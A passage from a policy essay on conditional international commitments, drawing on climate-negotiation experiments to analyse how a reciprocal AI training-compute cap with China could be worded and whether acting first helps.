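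This supports choosing one number that applies to everyone, such as a carbon price or a waiting period for new AI models. But a single number can be unfair, which was Bingaman's worry about treating Gambia like the United States. The people in the experiment also could not hide what they had paid, whereas a country might hide a training run.

A condition can be simple without requiring everyone to join. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, study promises of the form "I will contribute if at least *k* of us do", where each person chooses *k*. Someone who would gain only if at least seven out of ten people contributed can choose seven and avoid being one of only three contributors.

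An AI company could similarly promise to wait 60 days if at least four of its five closest rivals did the same. That condition would be easier to meet than Hassabis's, which requires every company and country to join, but the company would have to accept one rival that did not slow down.

### Who wants the answer to be yes

The numerical example in the first section shows why it matters whether those who set a condition work to make acceptance more likely. If the chance of acceptance is *p* and goodwill is *r*, a willing actor expects 2 + 2*p* + *r* from making an offer, and an unwilling actor that has to keep its word expects 2 − *p* + *r*.

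Suppose better inspection technology would raise *p* from 0.1 to 0.5. The willing actor would gain 0.8, so it should be ready to spend up to that much on the technology. The unwilling actor would lose 0.4, and would pay up to that much to stop anyone from developing it.

An actor that plans to break its promise expects 2 + *p* + *r*, so the same technology is worth 0.4 to it. If the technology costs 0.5, only the actor that plans to keep its promise has a reason to pay for it.

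Help that takes little effort or risk is much weaker evidence, especially when it earns goodwill of its own. Billingslea's empty seats for the Chinese delegation took almost no effort and made a good photograph. A company that lets evaluators work inside it takes more of a risk, because they may find and publish something embarrassing, but it also improves its reputation. Hagel's attempt to stop diplomats from recruiting developing countries is more informative, because it would have lowered *p*.

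### Redrafting a condition

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would cap training compute, the total number of calculations a developer's chips perform to train an AI model. It contains this sentence:

> The cap takes effect when China adopts equivalent limits.

The government could always find a reason not to apply the cap, even though this is worded as an offer. If China limited its largest companies, the government could point to a small one that China had missed. Nobody could settle what "equivalent" means, and the offer would never expire, so the government would never have to admit that it had failed.

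A better version, with invented dates and numbers, might be:

> From 1 July 2027, no developer may use more than 10²⁸ operations to train a model. Developers must report every training run above 10²⁶ operations. The limit falls to 10²⁷ operations if, by 31 December 2028, China enacts a limit of 10²⁷ or lower for Developers A, B, C and D and agrees to inspections. A Chinese limit that takes effect on the same day as this one counts. The Compute Commission must rule within 60 days of China's request. If it finds that China has met the condition, the lower limit takes effect 30 days later. The Commission must restore the higher limit if it finds that any of the four developers has broken the Chinese limit.

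The limit of 10²⁸ is unconditional. Even if China refused, the country would have a loose cap, and officials would have to set up the reporting system they would need for a tighter one. Domestic developers would lose some freedom even if Chinese developers lost none. Legislators could avoid this by setting the limit above anything developers plan to train, but it would then achieve very little.

Naming four developers stops the government from citing an obscure laboratory as proof that China has not complied. But China could move its most advanced work to a fifth developer. Legislators could let the Commission add names, though a hostile government might then press it to keep adding them until China gave up.

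The numerical threshold prevents the kind of argument Australians had about "comparable" targets, but it will go out of date. If developers get three times as much from each operation every year as they did the year before, a run of 10²⁷ operations two years from now will achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10²⁷ does today. That is almost as much as the looser limit allows now. Legislators would have to lower the threshold from time to time, and China would have to agree to match each reduction.

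A deadline stops the government from citing an offer after it has plainly failed. Legislators who want to keep the offer open have to vote for it again. But negotiators could lose a deal that was only weeks away, and Chinese officials could wait for the deadline to pass if they expected better terms afterwards.

The named judge keeps the government from simply denying that China has met the condition. Australia's independent adviser could only recommend a tougher target, so this draft makes the lower limit follow automatically from the Commission's ruling. But unelected officials would then be deciding a matter of national security, perhaps without access to secret intelligence. Legislators might want the power to overrule them by a public vote, which would let the country back out of its promise, though everyone would see it do so.

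Having both limits take effect on the same day solves a different problem. If each country's limit could start only after the other's, neither would ever start. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, designed a set of matching national laws to avoid this. They took the idea from an agreement among American states to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states have joined.

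In one example, country A offers to match half of the world's emissions cuts, up to 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut 8 billion tonnes if the world's total cuts reach 30 billion. The four offers total 34 billion, so all four take effect at once without a treaty.

Countries could therefore avoid some of the delay between negotiating a treaty and ratifying it. But Heitzig and colleagues assumed in their simulations that every country complied, and compliance would be the hardest part of an agreement between the United States and China.

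A precisely worded condition can lose votes, as it probably would have in the Senate in 1997. If a legislature can pass only a vague version, its members have not yet agreed on what they want from China.

### Does it help to go first?

Heitzig and colleagues concede that countries already acting unconditionally may be at a disadvantage in negotiations, because they have less left to offer. This is a serious objection to a floor, and theoretical models support it. Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, summarise a 1991 model by Michael Hoel in which a country that cuts emissions alone reduces the world's total. But if it cuts before negotiations, it weakens its own position, and the final agreement can leave total emissions higher than if it had waited. Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, likewise find that an early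 commitment makes an efficient agreement less likely, because it leaves less to gain from agreeing.

Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, tested that second model with 360 people in pairs. Each person could contribute 10 units to a project that benefited both. Contributing alone always meant a loss, and neither knew the other's costs. One made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which could include a payment in either direction. If the other accepted, both had to contribute.

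In the strictest version, pairs reached agreement 72% of the time when neither person had committed in advance, but only 36% of the time when the person making the offer had to contribute beforehand. That person could no longer sell a contribution and had to pay the other to join in.

But the early contribution still counted when the talks failed. Including that contribution, pairs gave an average of 13.6 out of a possible 20 units when one person committed early, and 14.4 when no one did. Going first halved the number of agreements but hardly changed the total. It mainly changed who contributed, since the person who had committed gave 10 of the 13.6 units.

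The gap in agreements shrank and was no longer statistically significant when people could still contribute after a failed negotiation. It widened again when the pairs could chat for three minutes beforehand, although agreement became more common both with and without the early commitment.

The people who committed early in this experiment had only money left to bargain with. The EU held back part of its offer, and the redrafted law holds back the difference between 10²⁸ and 10²⁷ operations. The result is a good reason not to concede everything before the talks, but a much weaker reason to promise nothing.

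Other experiments leave out the bargaining and test whether people follow a good example. *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023) combined the results of many of them and found that having someone go first significantly raised contributions. Followers gave about 79% of what the leader gave, so leaders gained less than followers, and few people were willing to lead.

Leaders did worse in some experiments. Sturm and Weimann asked 120 economics students to imagine that they headed delegations to a conference on emissions. In groups with a leader, the leader usually started close to the level that was best for the whole group, but most of the others took advantage of this. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, a two-person experiment, also found lower total contributions when one person went first. In both games, the more one person contributed,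 the smaller the benefit of an extra contribution by another, so followers had a reason to hold back.

Countries can respond to a leader in more ways than people in a laboratory can. Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues, in *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*, describe three ways one country's cuts can raise emissions elsewhere, an effect called leakage. Other countries may free-ride, burn the fossil fuel that has become cheaper, or take over energy-intensive industry. They also describe six ways a leader can lower others' emissions, for instance by developing cleaner technology or showing that a policy works and what it costs. They conclude that these benefits may well outweigh leakage, but most of the effects are hard to measure.

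The way a country words its pledge may matter too. In survey experiments, Aklin and colleagues told some people that a foreign country had promised a certain cut outright, and others that it had promised the same total but made the last 10 percentage points conditional. Those who heard the conditional version wanted their own country to do less. Bernauer, Dong and colleagues found strong public support in China for climate policy that did not depend on reciprocity. The Chinese government does not have to follow public opinion, but a foreign politician should not assume that the Chinese public would insist on others going first.

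The research does not establish in general whether first steps raise or lower others' contributions. People often follow an example, but only partly, and a large concession before a negotiation can make a deal harder to reach. Committing to a modest minimum while holding a larger offer in reserve fits these results better than doing nothing or giving everything at once.

### Honest conditions that fail

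A condition can go unmet even when the country that set it acted in good faith. *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* (2012) examines offers like the EU's and finds that a cut by any major emitter lowers the cost of cuts for all the others. That makes more agreements possible, but the savings alone seem too small to change other countries' policies, so even a perfectly drafted EU offer could have failed.

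*Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (2018) reports an experiment with one leader and three followers in which the leader promised to give more if the others did. It helped if the promise was credible and if keeping it made a real difference to the followers. But neither factor had a significant effect when the leader took a disproportionate share of the gains. This is a warning for Americans who want a joint slowdown that preserves their lead in AI.

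Formal pledges don't guarantee lower emissions either. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) tested pledges, fines for missing them and evaluation by other participants, and found that the agreements did not reduce emissions.

A condition can nevertheless help two sides cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. An unconditional promise to cooperate leaves the other side free to take advantage. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a conditional commitment can solve this problem, but that such commitments are typically much harder to construct.

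Critics can also misuse the word "blocking" to dismiss a concern that is fair even though the condition based on it is unlikely to be met. Byrd was right that China's emissions would grow quickly, and an official who worries about a Chinese military advantage in AI may be right too.

A more useful reply is to offer terms that address the worry and that the other side could accept, such as inspections before any cap takes effect. If the people who raised the worry also reject those terms, they should explain what is still missing.

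Some people who demand reciprocity will have a good reason to reject every version of a cap. If no inspection could detect a hidden training run, for example, better drafting would not make a cap safe to accept. People who believe this should say that they oppose a cap on any terms, as Dodge and Hochberg do, instead of promising to accept one when China does. Their opponents can then argue about whether inspections would work.
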